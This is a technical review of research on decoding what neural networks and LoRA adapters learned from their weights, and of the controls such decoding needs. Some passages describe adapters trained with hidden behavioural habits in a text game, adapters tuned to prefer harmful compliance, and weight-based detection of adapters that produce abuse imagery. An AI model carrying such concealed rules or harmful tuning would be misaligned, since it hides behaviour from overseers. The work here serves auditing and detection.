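Xu and colleagues used one dataset for each domain in that experiment and split it into three non-overlapping parts. The scores therefore measure clustering by dataset, and even the high score for activations is not evidence that a new medical dataset would be close to the old one. The low score for weights does not rule out linear decoding, because clustering counts differences in all of the roughly 20 million coordinates, while a linear classifier can give most of them a coefficient near zero.

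Some evidence suggests that a dataset affects the sizes of adapter weights similarly in different base models. Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, measured how widely the weights vary in each type of matrix and found nearly the same pattern in two language models fine-tuned on the same data. This fits with the results of Rane, who recognised datasets perfectly from weight statistics, but Ye and colleagues used only two datasets and did not test a classifier.

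### Attributes of the training data

Decoders have had more success with attributes of the training data. Han and colleagues, who developed the standard form for adapters in *W2T*, tested it on three large populations:

- 10,177 image adapters, each fine-tuned on 21 pictures of one person from the face collection CelebA, with 40 facial attributes as labels
- 11,788 image adapters, each fine-tuned on one photograph from the bird collection CUB, with 312 attributes
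- 20,000 language-model adapters, each fine-tuned on one short text from the GoEmotions dataset, with 28 emotions

They fitted decoders on 80% of each population, used 10% to monitor fitting and tested on the remaining 10%. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen adapter with an attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

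| Decoder | Faces | Birds | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network, raw factors | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.494 |
| Convolutional network, raw factors | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| Vision transformer, raw factors | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.498 |
| GLNet | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.478 |
| W2T | 0.896 | 0.737 | 0.613 |

Decoders that took the raw factors scored close to chance almost everywhere. GLNet, which Putterman and colleagues designed to treat equivalent pairs of factors alike, matched W2T on faces without using the standard form. Removing the ambiguity is therefore what matters for faces, and there is more than one way to do it. When Han and colleagues gave the W2T network flattened factors instead of the standard form, its scores on faces fell close to those of the other raw-factor decoders. Removing either of two main parts of the network lowered its scores much less.

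On emotions, only W2T was clearly above chance, and its predictions were still poor. Its macro-F1 score, which averages over the emotions and penalises both missed and false detections, was 5.7%.

Han and colleagues describe the last step of W2T as a linear classifier, but most of the decoder comes before it. Learned projections turn the directions into vectors with fewer entries, which a small neural network then rescales using the singular values. One transformer combines the directions within each weight matrix, and another combines the matrices. Most of the training adjusts all these parts together with the classifier to predict the attributes.

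The face decoder has 17.75 million parameters. A final stage that maps 128 numbers through 64 units to 40 scores would have about 11,000 of them, less than 0.1%. The input to that stage is therefore a nonlinear description already adapted to the labels. The results show that the weights contain information about the attributes, but without a linear classifier on BA for comparison, they don't show that this information is linearly decodable.

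The three splits also differ in difficulty. Each CelebA person has only one adapter, so the face decoder had to work on people absent from the fitting data. CUB has about 59 photographs of each of its 200 species, so nearly every test bird has others of its species in the fitting data. A decoder could do quite well by identifying the species and predicting its usual colours and beak shape.

The task is easier when a population has several adapters per person. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) fitted linear directions for facial attributes, mainly to edit faces. They used adapters from a collection of 64,974, which covers only 9,256 synthetic people, with a median of six adapters each. They split the data by adapter, so the same person could appear in both the fitting and test data. They fitted the directions on 5,734 adapters. If they chose these at random,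 then for a test adapter from a person with six, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of the other five was in the fitting data. They therefore describe their test scores as optimistic.

### Directions and new image sources

In a UK AI Security Institute study, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) used the directions that Rane's statistics leave out. They wanted to detect adapters that produce child sexual abuse material without using them to generate any images. They developed their method on 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose subjects were faces, plant and animal genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The adapters' rank, learning rate and optimiser varied at random.

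Joining the output direction with the largest singular value from each of 16 updates gives a vector of 12,480 numbers. A rank-1 update has the form γwaᵀ, where a determines which inputs activate it, w is what it adds to the output and γ is its strength. Its leading output direction is w, apart from length and sign, whatever the strength. A logistic regression on these vectors identified the subject category with an AUROC of 0.976. It could not recover the rank, learning rate or optimiser, so the directions seem to depend little on how training was set up.

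Africa and colleagues compared several descriptions of the same updates:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leading output directions | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values of each update | 0.959 |
| Average of each row of the update | 0.872 |
| Size of each update | 0.850 |

The row averages are the only input in the table that is a linear function of the update BA, since finding a leading direction or a singular value is a nonlinear step. Their score of 0.872 is therefore evidence of linear decodability in the strict sense. A linear classifier trained on the full update might score higher, because averaging forces all the weights in a row to share one coefficient.

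The researchers also repeated the method of Liu and colleagues on adapters of a single rank, and it reached only 0.673. Raw factors had separated 140 artists almost perfectly, but they were poor at distinguishing seven broad categories in a population of adapters with more varied training.

Each of the seven categories came from a different image collection, so a classifier could again succeed by recognising the source. Singular values scored almost as well as directions, much as Rane's size statistics were enough to recognise datasets. Birds allowed a harder test because they appeared in both CUB and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that includes woodpeckers. A classifier fitted with birds from both sources separated birds from everything else with an AUROC of 0.957. When it was fitted with only the CUB birds, its AUROC on the iNaturalist woodpeckers was 0.77, and with the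 two sources swapped it was 0.85. The comparison adapters included iNaturalist butterflies, so recognising the collection's general look would not have been enough. The directions therefore carry some information about birds that is common to both sources, but a good part of the original score depended on recognising the source.

All 300 face adapters were trained on images from one collection and differed in whether the people appeared to be children, youths or adults. A simple classifier separated the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Differences between collections cannot explain this result, but the experiment does not test whether the classifier would work on adapters trained on another collection.

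Directions were also the most informative features in a small study of language models. Paul (2026) trained some adapters to prefer harmful responses and others to prefer unhelpful ones in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. A logistic regression separated the two groups perfectly, but the test set contained only five adapters. The regression's coefficients for direction features were on average 30 times as large as those for size features. Adapters with the same objective had learned from the same 200 examples with the same seed and differed mainly in training time, so this test also didn't include adapters trained on unseen datasets.

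A related classifier failed on adapters made by a different method. Paul fitted it to separate ordinary adapters from ones with harmful or unhelpful preferences. It then scored adapters built directly from activation differences, without gradient descent, and rated all of them lower for unwanted change than every adapter trained on those preferences. The constructed adapters produced incoherent text, so this was an extreme case, but like Rane's rank-64 adapters, they show that a classifier can depend strongly on how its examples were made.

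### Why attributes look easier than domains

The strong and weak results fit together once the tests are sorted by what was new in them:

| What the classifier predicted | Adapters in population | What was new in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text dataset | 36 | Another run on a known dataset | 100% correct |
| Text domain | 36 | The dataset | 41.7% correct |
| Image subject | 957 | Adapters from known collections | AUROC 0.976 |
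| Bird or not | 957 | The collection the birds came from | AUROC 0.77 and 0.85 |
| Facial attributes | 10,177 | The person, within a known collection | AUROC 0.896 |

Rane provides the clearest evidence that the split matters, because the adapters, statistics and type of classifier were kept the same. The classifier could identify every dataset, and therefore every domain, when it was fitted on data that included a run on the same dataset, but it got fewer than half of the domains right without such a run. The bird test shows a similar but smaller drop with images and directions.

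The weak domain result has more to do with the small number of independent datasets than with the small number of adapters. The classifier of Africa and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.87 on adapters from known sources with only three adapters per category for fitting, and Rane had four to eight per domain. But when Rane tested a medical dataset, the classifier had only three other medical datasets to learn from, and for mathematics it had only two. If the three medical datasets happened to contain mostly short answers, the classifier could not tell whether short answers or medical content had produced a pattern in the weights.

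The facial-attribute decoder learned from adapters for more than 8,000 people. People with glasses differ in age, hair and skin colour, so the decoder can find what their adapters have in common. But all the pictures came from one collection, CelebA. Han and colleagues also applied the decoder to adapters for a closely related base model, and its AUROC barely changed, but those adapters were trained on CelebA too. The decoder scored well on new people, but we don't know how well it would handle a new collection, which is the harder test that Rane set for domains.

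The choice of features probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. The activations came from running each model on a fixed set of prompts, so the base model and the adapter's weights together determine them. The information that let the activation classifier reach 61.1% on new datasets must therefore be in the weights, even if a linear classifier cannot extract it directly. Rane proposes using singular directions next. If they brought the weight classifier close to 61.1% on the same splits, the size statistics would be the main limitation. If they did not, the cause could be the small number of datasets, or the information might be in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read.

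## Recovering the parts of a rule, not only its name

A rule such as "Answer yes if the first quarter of the string contains an odd number of a's" combines a letter, a place and a condition. As with Clemens's automata, a decoder could identify the rule without detecting any of these parts. To find out whether the parts can be decoded from the weights, a researcher has to test the decoder on rules that were not in its training data but whose parts were.

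No published study appears to have used a linear decoder to recover the parts of a rule from the weights of trained networks. The closest studies either use a linear decoder to recover something else or recover the parts by another method.

### A test with held-out combinations

Suppose each rule specifies which letter to count (a, b, c or d), which quarter of the string to count it in, and what the count must be (odd, exactly one, at least one or at least two). That makes 64 rules. A researcher could train 50 networks on each rule, for a total of 3,200. The networks should all start from the same weights but train on different random strings, since linear decoders do poorly on networks that start from different weights. Half the training strings for each rule should have the answer "yes", because otherwise the output bias alone could reveal what the count must be.

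The researcher then numbers the four options for each part from 0 to 3 and holds out the 16 rules whose three numbers add up to 0, 4 or 8. Each option still appears in 12 of the remaining 48 rules, and each pair of options from different parts appears in three. For each part, the researcher fits a linear decoder to 40 networks from each of these 48 rules. The other ten networks from each rule are used to check how well the decoders recognise rules they were fitted on. The main test is whether the decoders can also identify the parts of the 16 held-out rules from their 800 networks.

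The possible outcomes are easy to tell apart:

| What the decoder does | Each part, known rules | Each part, held-out rules | All three parts, held-out rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Infers each part from the other two | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Finds the most similar known rule | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Decodes the parts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row shows how accuracy on individual parts can mislead. Every held-out rule has nine known rules that differ from it in only one part. A decoder that matches a network to one of these and looks up the parts, as in the four-teacher example, gets two of the three right. It scores 67% on individual parts, compared with 25% for guessing, but never gets a whole held-out rule right. The share of networks with all three parts correct is therefore the more informative measure. A real decoder would probably get all three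 right for some networks but not others. If it got each part right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all three right for 51% of networks.

The 800 test networks cover only 16 new rules, so, as with Rane's adapters, the evidence is weaker than the number of networks suggests. The researcher could repeat the experiment three times, holding out the rules whose numbers leave a remainder of 1, then 2, then 3 when divided by 4, so that each of the 64 rules is tested as a new rule once. A second population with separate starting weights would show how much the result depends on the shared start.

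### What linear decoders have managed so far

One linear decoder has already worked on new combinations of parts. In the ResNet9 population of Horwitz and colleagues, each network trained on 25 of 50 image categories. There are about 126 trillion such combinations, so practically every test network had a new one, and the decoder was still correct on 84.4% of the categories. But the categories are parts of a training set, and their effects on the weights may roughly add up, while the parts of a rule can interact much more. In the example above, the letter a matters only in the chosen quarter of the string.

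Fehr and Torr (2026), in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, trained a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It received three worked examples of a transformation of a row of coloured cells, such as mirroring it, and produced all of the roughly 1,400 parameters of a small network to carry it out. A linear classifier identified the transformation from the generated weights with 60.9% accuracy, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 14 transformations. The weights overlapped most for closely related transformations, such as the different versions of "move".

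In another version, the hypernetwork also received a fixed code for the transformation, and the classifier's accuracy rose to 100%. This is weak evidence about rules, because the classifier may have recovered only that code from the weights.

Fehr and Torr also left ten combinations of two transformations, such as mirroring and then filling, out of the hypernetwork's training. When they measured how well the generated networks performed on these combinations, only 1% of outputs were completely correct even in the better version. Fehr and Torr did not test whether a decoder for "mirror" fitted on single transformations also works on the combinations. That test would not have been informative, because it requires networks that can carry out the combined rule.

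### Non-linear decoders and compiled programs

Atkinson tested new combinations with a non-linear decoder. Each of the 60,000 networks had learned to distinguish one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the rest. The networks shared a pretrained first part, and only the last 400,000 weights started from fresh random values. The decoder, a transformer with 400 million parameters, ranked the classes by how likely each was to be the one the network had learned. After Atkinson added copies of the networks with reordered hidden units to the decoder's training data, it ranked the right class first for 71.3% of unseen networks and in the top ten for 86.2%.

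Atkinson then applied the decoder to networks trained to recognise two classes, which is a simple rule of the form "class A or class B". At least one of the classes was in the top ten for 56.0% of these networks, and both were for 8.1%, so each correct class made the top ten about 32% of the time on average. A random ranking would put both classes there only about once in 11,000 attempts, so the decoder recovered some information about the parts of the rule. But it recovered each class far less reliably than it did for networks trained on a single class. Some of the drop may be due to the decoder's training data, in which every network had exactly one correct answer.

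A program would describe a rule's parts much more fully. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. Some instructions move information between positions in a sequence, as attention does, and others compute something at each position separately. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It translates each instruction into a ready-made block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers and reserves separate dimensions of the transformer's internal state for each variable.

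The Tracr compiler can quickly produce networks with known programs because it involves no training. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and trained a transformer to write each program from the compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of its outputs matched the original exactly and 73% computed the same function. In one case, it wrote "the absolute value of x" where the original had "x if x is positive, otherwise 0", which is equivalent because x was never negative in that program.

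These scores do not show whether the decoder assembled programs from their parts or recalled similar ones. The test programs were new random draws, but Thurnherr and Riesen did not exclude any combinations of instructions from the fitting data. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs. Many test programs must therefore have had an equivalent among the 533,000, and recalling that equivalent would count as a success. The decoder may well have assembled some programs from parts, but measuring how often would require testing it on combinations left out of the fitting data.

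Compiled weights are also unusually easy to read because they are mostly zeros and have an orderly layout. Trained weights are dense and irregular, and Thurnherr and Riesen list this difference as an obstacle to practical use. Compiled weights also give each variable separate dimensions, which might suit a linear decoder, but Thurnherr and Riesen did not try one.

### Skill documents and hidden rules in adapters

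A skill is a document that tells a language model how to handle a certain kind of request. Developers can convert a skill into a LoRA adapter, which saves space in the prompt, but people can't read the adapter. *From LoRA to Language* (Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover skill documents from adapters that a hypernetwork generated from them.

A small transformer that took summaries of an adapter's weights as input picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. Recovering the document's contents was much harder. A second model was trained to convert the weights into a learned prompt, from which a language model wrote the document. The generated documents covered 22.7% of the original's key instructions, but they still covered 22.5% when the weights came from an adapter for a different skill, so almost nothing the system got right depended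 on which adapter it was given.

The team also measured how much more probable the original document became when the system received the right adapter instead of a wrong one. The gain was about one bit per 1,000 tokens, while picking one skill out of the 11,000 used for training takes about 13.4 bits. The weights held more information than the system used, since a different decoder could identify every test document. When trained on only eight skills, the system learned to use the adapters fully, so the difficulty seems to be learning a general translation from weights to text.

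Another method recovered more from the weights alone. It looked up the words associated with each update, retrieved similar instructions from other documents, and had a language model write a document from this material. The document covered 22.3% of the key instructions, compared with 1.6% for a wrong adapter. Running the adapter inside its base model, with a small extra adapter trained to make the model write the document, raised coverage to 39–44%.

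These adapters were trained on documents, so some of them may store the wording itself. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues also studied adapters that learned rules only from examples of behaviour. They trained adapters to play ALFWorld, a text-based household game, using example games with an arbitrary habit added. One adapter learned to give the command "inventory" just before the winning move, and it did so in 87% of test games. Another learned to give the command "look" right after first picking something up, and it did so in 85%. The base model never followed either rule.

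The team then looked for the rules in the weights. They took the main singular directions of each update, passed them through the model's output layer as if they were internal states, and ranked the words in the vocabulary by their scores. "Inventory" came first in some rankings for the adapter with the inventory rule. But "inventory", "look" and most of the game's other commands also came first in some rankings for an ALFWorld adapter with no hidden rule.

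This method gives every word many chances to rank first. The base model has 28 layers, the team examined two matrices in each, and a singular direction can point either way, so even one direction per matrix produces 112 rankings. All the adapters had also learned to play the same game, so it is not surprising that the game's commands ranked highly somewhere in each of them.

Changes in activations were more specific. The team measured how each adapter changed the model's internal state at 200 points in the game and subtracted the average change for the three adapters. At one layer, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with the inventory rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. The team chose that layer after seeing the results. The method also requires running the model, and it recovers only the rule's command, not when to give it. An AI agent that could play the game with both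 the base model and the adapted one did better, stating the hidden rule correctly in 10 of 12 sessions.

A later adapter in the same study learned to give the command "inventory" right after first picking something up, combining the command from one of these rules with the timing from the other. If researchers had many adapters for each combination, they could fit separate decoders for command and timing and run the held-out test.

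### Reading a formula from the first layer

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, recovered the parts of a rule from weights without training a decoder. Their networks learned Boolean formulas such as

(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or (x₂ and x₆) or …

Here 16 true-or-false inputs form eight pairs, and the answer is yes if both inputs in any pair are true. The inputs can be paired in 2,027,025 ways, so a decoder that could only identify whole formulas would need a separate label for each pairing.

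The algorithm depends on how the networks compute these formulas. If a hidden unit has equal positive weights from x₃ and x₁₁ and a suitable negative bias, it becomes active when both inputs are true but not when only one is. In the trained network that Adler and colleagues examined in detail, several hidden units responded to each pair in this way, and each unit responded to several pairs. Paired inputs therefore had nearly the same weights into the units that push the answer towards yes. Their weights into the units that push it towards no tended to be opposite, so they cancel when both inputs are true.

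The algorithm uses this pattern:

1. Replace every first-layer weight with its absolute value, so that equal and opposite weights look the same.
2. For each input, list its weights into all the hidden units. This is the input's column in the weight matrix.
3. Calculate the correlation between this column and every other column.
4. Choose the input with the highest correlation as the partner.

For example, suppose one input has weights of (2, 0.1, −1, 0.2) into four hidden units and its partner has (2.1, 0.2, 1.1, 0.1). The correlation between their weights is 0.58, but the correlation between the absolute values is above 0.99. The algorithm treats each input separately, so it can match x₃ with x₁₁ but match x₁₁ with a different input.

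Adler and colleagues varied the size of the hidden layer and the number of training examples, using ten random formulas for each setting. When a network had enough examples to reach a low error rate on new inputs, the algorithm recovered nearly all the pairs. This makes sense if the matching columns are part of how the network computes the formula, because memorising the examples would not require them. But the algorithm assigns a partner to every input even if the network is untrained, so its output alone isn't evidence that the network learned any pairs, and the error rate has to be checked separately.

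This algorithm has no fitting data, so every formula is new to it. It relies instead on an assumption about the form of the rule. Adler and colleagues knew that each formula consisted of pairs and designed the algorithm to look for them. The algorithm would need changes to recover, say, a formula with three inputs in each group.

A linear decoder would have trouble with the same networks if each started from different random weights. All 16 inputs play the same role in every formula, so the average weight from x₃ is the same whether its partner is x₁₁ or x₅. Correlations between columns avoid this problem as Gram matrices do, so the algorithm does not need the networks to share starting weights.

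### Turning trained transformers into programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) also used a designed algorithm in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, but applied it to small transformers trained on tasks such as copying a string, finding its most common symbol or checking brackets.

Their first step, which needs little more than the weights, multiplies matrices so that their rows and columns stand for symbols and positions instead of hidden dimensions. For instance, an attention head becomes a set of tables showing how strongly each symbol or position attends to every other. These tables do not depend on the arbitrary order of the hidden dimensions, and together with the other layers they form a program in a variant of RASP. The program is exactly equivalent to the transformer if linear operations can replace the normalisation layers, which rescale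 the transformer's internal state.

But the program is too long to be useful, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. So in the second step, Huang and colleagues run the transformer on many inputs and remove the instructions that make little difference to its predictions. Where possible, they replace the remaining tables with simple instructions such as "attend to the same symbol" or "attend to the previous position". They accept the simplified program if it makes the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs.

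The method often produced a short program when the transformer also worked on strings longer than those in its training data, and failed when the transformer did not. Recovery again went together with generalisation, and one likely reason is that a network that has not learned a general rule contains no short program to find. But the second step relies on running the transformer, so the results do not show that the weights alone are enough to identify which instructions matter.

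### Comparing networks instead of decoding them

Another way to look for shared parts is to compare networks directly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) compared two separately trained transformers that had learned Rule 150. This rule updates a row of 0s and 1s by making a cell 1 if an odd number of the left, centre and right cells (L, C and R) are 1. During training, Gray withheld the correct output for one of the eight possible combinations of these cells, and both transformers learned it from its effects on later rows.

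Gray then fitted a polynomial to each transformer, with coefficients for the individual cells and their products. Rule 150 can be written as

L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR

The fitted coefficients for the products ranged from −25.3 to 46.1, close to the ratio of −2 to 4 in the formula. But Gray fitted these polynomials over the three input bits, so they describe the transformers' behaviour, not their weights. A polynomial with eight coefficients can match any outputs for the eight possible inputs. Two networks that compute Rule 150 will therefore have similar polynomials whatever their weights. Gray claims only that the transformers compute the same function, and notes that different circuits could compute it.

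Gray's experiments also show why a population of networks needs checking before it is used for the held-out test. When Gray withheld certain combinations from training, some transformers learned a different rule that fit the remaining data. Labelling these networks "Rule 150" would be a mistake, and only their behaviour on the withheld combination reveals it.

Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) compared weights in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*. They fine-tuned copies of one language model on 15 roles from nine games. In Taboo, for example, one player gives clues to a word without using forbidden words, and the other guesses it. For each pair of roles, they compared the five strongest input directions of the displacements in 96 weight matrices. Their overlap score is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

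The average overlap was 0.406 for two roles in the same game and 0.239 for roles in different games. Random directions would give about 0.0015. Two roles in the same game share vocabulary and message format as well as rules, so this difference does not show that the weights reflect the rules.

The team then tested whether training on one role improved performance in another, which might indicate a shared skill. Overlap was a poor guide to this:

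| Pair of roles | Overlap | Change in performance, each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a partner how to draw a grid; working out whether two players have the same grid | 0.447 | +10.0 and +6.9 points |
| Giving clues in Taboo; guessing in Taboo | 0.357 | −13.3 and −12.5 points |
| Telling a partner how to draw a grid; describing a grid so that a partner can pick it out | 0.165 | +20.0 and −12.9 points |

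The roles in the last pair both involve describing a grid, yet their overlap is below the average for different games. Training on one greatly helped the other, but the reverse did harm. The overlap score is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference. Momentè and colleagues conclude that similarity between weight changes identifies the game and the player's role but does not explain which games help with which others.

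## Controls that a decoding result needs

A weight decoder can score well for reasons unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. For example, Rane's pilot classifier seemed to recognise domains but was only recognising datasets. A control usually rules out only one such reason, so a convincing result needs several controls.

### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Suppose a researcher has 300 networks with 14,000 weights each and labels every network by tossing a coin. A linear classifier can still reproduce all 300 labels. It needs coefficients a and a bias b that satisfy

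a·wᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1 to 300

where wᵢ is the weight vector of network i, and yᵢ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. This gives 300 equations with 14,001 unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of labels if the networks are in general position, which here means that no network's vector is a weighted sum of the others with coefficients that add up to 1. Random variation in training makes such a coincidence practically impossible, unless the population contains, say, two copies of one network.

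A linear classifier can therefore fit any of the 2³⁰⁰ possible labellings perfectly. By the same argument, it can fit any labelling of n points in general position if there are at least n − 1 dimensions. In a plane, it can fit any labelling of three points that do not lie on a line, but not every labelling of four, as the example of the four teachers showed.

The problem can persist even when networks outnumber weights. With 28,002 networks in general position, twice the number of unknowns, a linear classifier can still fit exactly half of all labellings perfectly. A classifier fitted to coin-toss labels would be right half the time on new networks, so only accuracy on new networks is evidence of decoding.

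### Choosing the penalty and the layer

Regularisation is the usual remedy for having too many coefficients. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the fitting error plus λ‖a‖², where a larger λ penalises large coefficients more. The best a is then a weighted sum of the fitting networks' vectors, because any component at right angles to all of them would raise the penalty without changing any fitted score. In the example, 300 numbers therefore determine all 14,000 coefficients.

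But 300 numbers are still enough to fit 300 random binary labels when λ is small. Regularisation can improve accuracy on new networks, but a good fit to the training networks still isn't evidence that the labels can be decoded. When λ is very large, the coefficient vector points along the difference between the two class averages.

The researcher chooses λ and often also which layer to read, and these choices can inflate the result. Suppose each network has 50 layers, none of which contains information about the label, and the researcher tests one decoder per layer on the same 100 networks. Each decoder will be right about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the 50 results are independent, the best of them will average about 61%. Layers of the same network are related, so the inflation would probably be smaller in practice, but reporting the best layer's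 test score is still misleading.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

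Nested selection avoids the problem by making every choice without the test networks. Horwitz and colleagues fitted a decoder to each layer and picked the layer whose decoder did best on a separate validation set. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, the Google team tried 1,000 configurations for each combination of predictor, input and image collection. They compared the configurations by cross-validation on the fitting networks and used the test networks only once, to evaluate the best configuration.

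### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

In a shuffled-label control, the researcher reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty. This checks whether overfitting or careless selection could have produced the score even if the labels were unrelated to the weights. By chance alone, the real labels would score higher than all of 99 shuffles at most once in 100 times.

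The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the population. If the label is a domain and each dataset has two runs, both runs must receive the same new label. Otherwise the shuffled labels no longer always match across runs on the same dataset, as the real labels do, and this makes the real labels too easy to tell apart from chance.

Even a proper shuffle is a weak control, because real labels will be easier to decode than shuffled ones if they correlate with anything in the weights. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, describe a similar weakness in tests on activations. They used linear probes to look for physical quantities in the activations of networks trained to solve physical equations, and every quantity they tried passed a shuffling test easily. The quantities vary smoothly over space and time, as do the activations of almost any network, and shuffling destroys that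 smoothness.

One study compared each trained network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of shock waves, a probe recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.66. The score was below 0.08 on 95% of the comparison networks, so the result can't be explained by a pattern that any network of the same shape would show.

When a decoder reads weights rather than activations, untrained networks can be used to check for label leaks. An untrained network's activations can reveal a good deal about its input, but its weights cannot contain anything about a dataset it has never seen. If a decoder can predict the labels from the starting weights, the labels must have leaked into the set-up, perhaps because the researcher used different seeds or initialisation methods for different tasks. Eilertsen and colleagues found that traces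 of the initialisation method can last until the end of training, so such a leak could raise the score on trained networks too.

This control is trivial in a Model Tree because all the starting weights are identical. Networks trained on the same inputs with random answers would be more informative. If a decoder gives them the same label as networks trained on the correct answers, it has detected the inputs rather than the rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further comparisons for activations, such as partly trained networks and networks with only one block reset, and notes that each tests something different.

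### What settings and norms already predict

A decoder may merely infer the label from traces of the training settings. Researchers can check for this by giving a predictor only those settings. The Google team did this for all four of its image collections, and seven settings together predicted test accuracy with an R² between 0.918 and 0.935. No single setting explained this result, and the learning rate alone never gave an R² above 0.035.

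For CIFAR-10, the settings alone left 6.6% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding the weights reduced this to 2.1%. This comparison is more informative than the score for weights alone because it measures what the weights add to the settings. When networks fall into a few families, an even simpler baseline is to predict the family average for each network. That baseline accounted for most of one regression's apparent success on CIFAR-10.

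A baseline that uses only the sizes of the weights tests whether decoding depends on how the weights are arranged. The Google team's boosted trees reached an R² of 0.960 to 0.983 using eight numbers, one norm for the weights and one for the biases in each of four layers. This was almost as high as with the full weight vector. When the labels are tasks, one task may have more data or longer training, which makes the weights move further. A decoder could then identify the task from that distance alone.

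### Deciding what to hold out

A random split often puts near-copies of the test networks in the fitting set. To avoid this, the Google team used only one seed per combination of settings. They also described a possible leak in an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, which predicted the gap between a network's training and test accuracy. That study used three seeds per combination and did not keep the three networks on the same side of the split. The variance of the gap was about 10⁻⁵ among networks that differed only in their seed, compared with 10⁻³ overall. A predictor could therefore explain roughly 99% of the variation by identifying a network's settings and returning the gap of another network with the same settings.

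What the researcher should hold out depends on the claim:

| What the researcher holds out | False conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|
| Whole training runs, with all their snapshots | The decoder works on new networks, when it recognises other snapshots of the same run |
| All seeds of a combination of settings | The weights reveal the outcome, when the decoder recalls what those settings usually produce |
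| Whole datasets | The decoder recognises a domain, when it recognises datasets |
| Whole families, such as an architecture or activation function | The pattern is general, when it exists only in the families used for fitting |

The training and test data for a decoder should at least be split by run. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) does this for nine model zoos. A decoder of rules also needs a split by combinations of the rules' parts.

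The margin of error should match the split. If a test has m networks per dataset or rule, and the decoder's successes on two networks from the same group have correlation ρ, the variance of the accuracy is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent networks. For example, in a test with 16 new rules and 50 networks per rule, ρ = 0.5 gives a factor of 25.5, so the 800 networks are equivalent to about 31 independent ones. Resampling whole rules or datasets accounts for this correlation, which is why the interval for Rane's weight-based domain result includes chance accuracy.

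### Lessons from activation probes

Researchers who probe activations met many of these problems earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal states of the language model ELMo. They worried that a probe might simply memorise which words are nouns and which are verbs. So they built a control task in which every distinct word receives one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

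| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored 0.1 points higher but had far more capacity to memorise. Selectivity could also change which layer looked best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4).

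Belinkov's review treats control tasks as one of several ways to put a probe's accuracy in context, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents them as a baseline in 2026. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe, since a representation that makes words easy to identify also helps.

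Control tasks can be adapted to weights by assigning a random label to each dataset, instead of each word, and using that label for all runs on the dataset. Rane's pilot classifier could learn any grouping of known datasets, so its selectivity would be zero. Holding out whole datasets makes the random labels unlearnable.

A finer control shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles them among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because success in its experiments depends partly on position. All 50 of the main probes still beat their controls. A researcher decoding from weights could shuffle labels among networks with the same optimiser, ancestor and training length.

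A linear weight decoder can usually fit arbitrary labels for every network, so its capacity cannot be assumed to be low just because it is linear. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more constrained. It had about a thousand coefficients per tag and almost 40,000 training sentences, so it could not fit arbitrary labels for every word.

### Digits, carries and overlapping concepts

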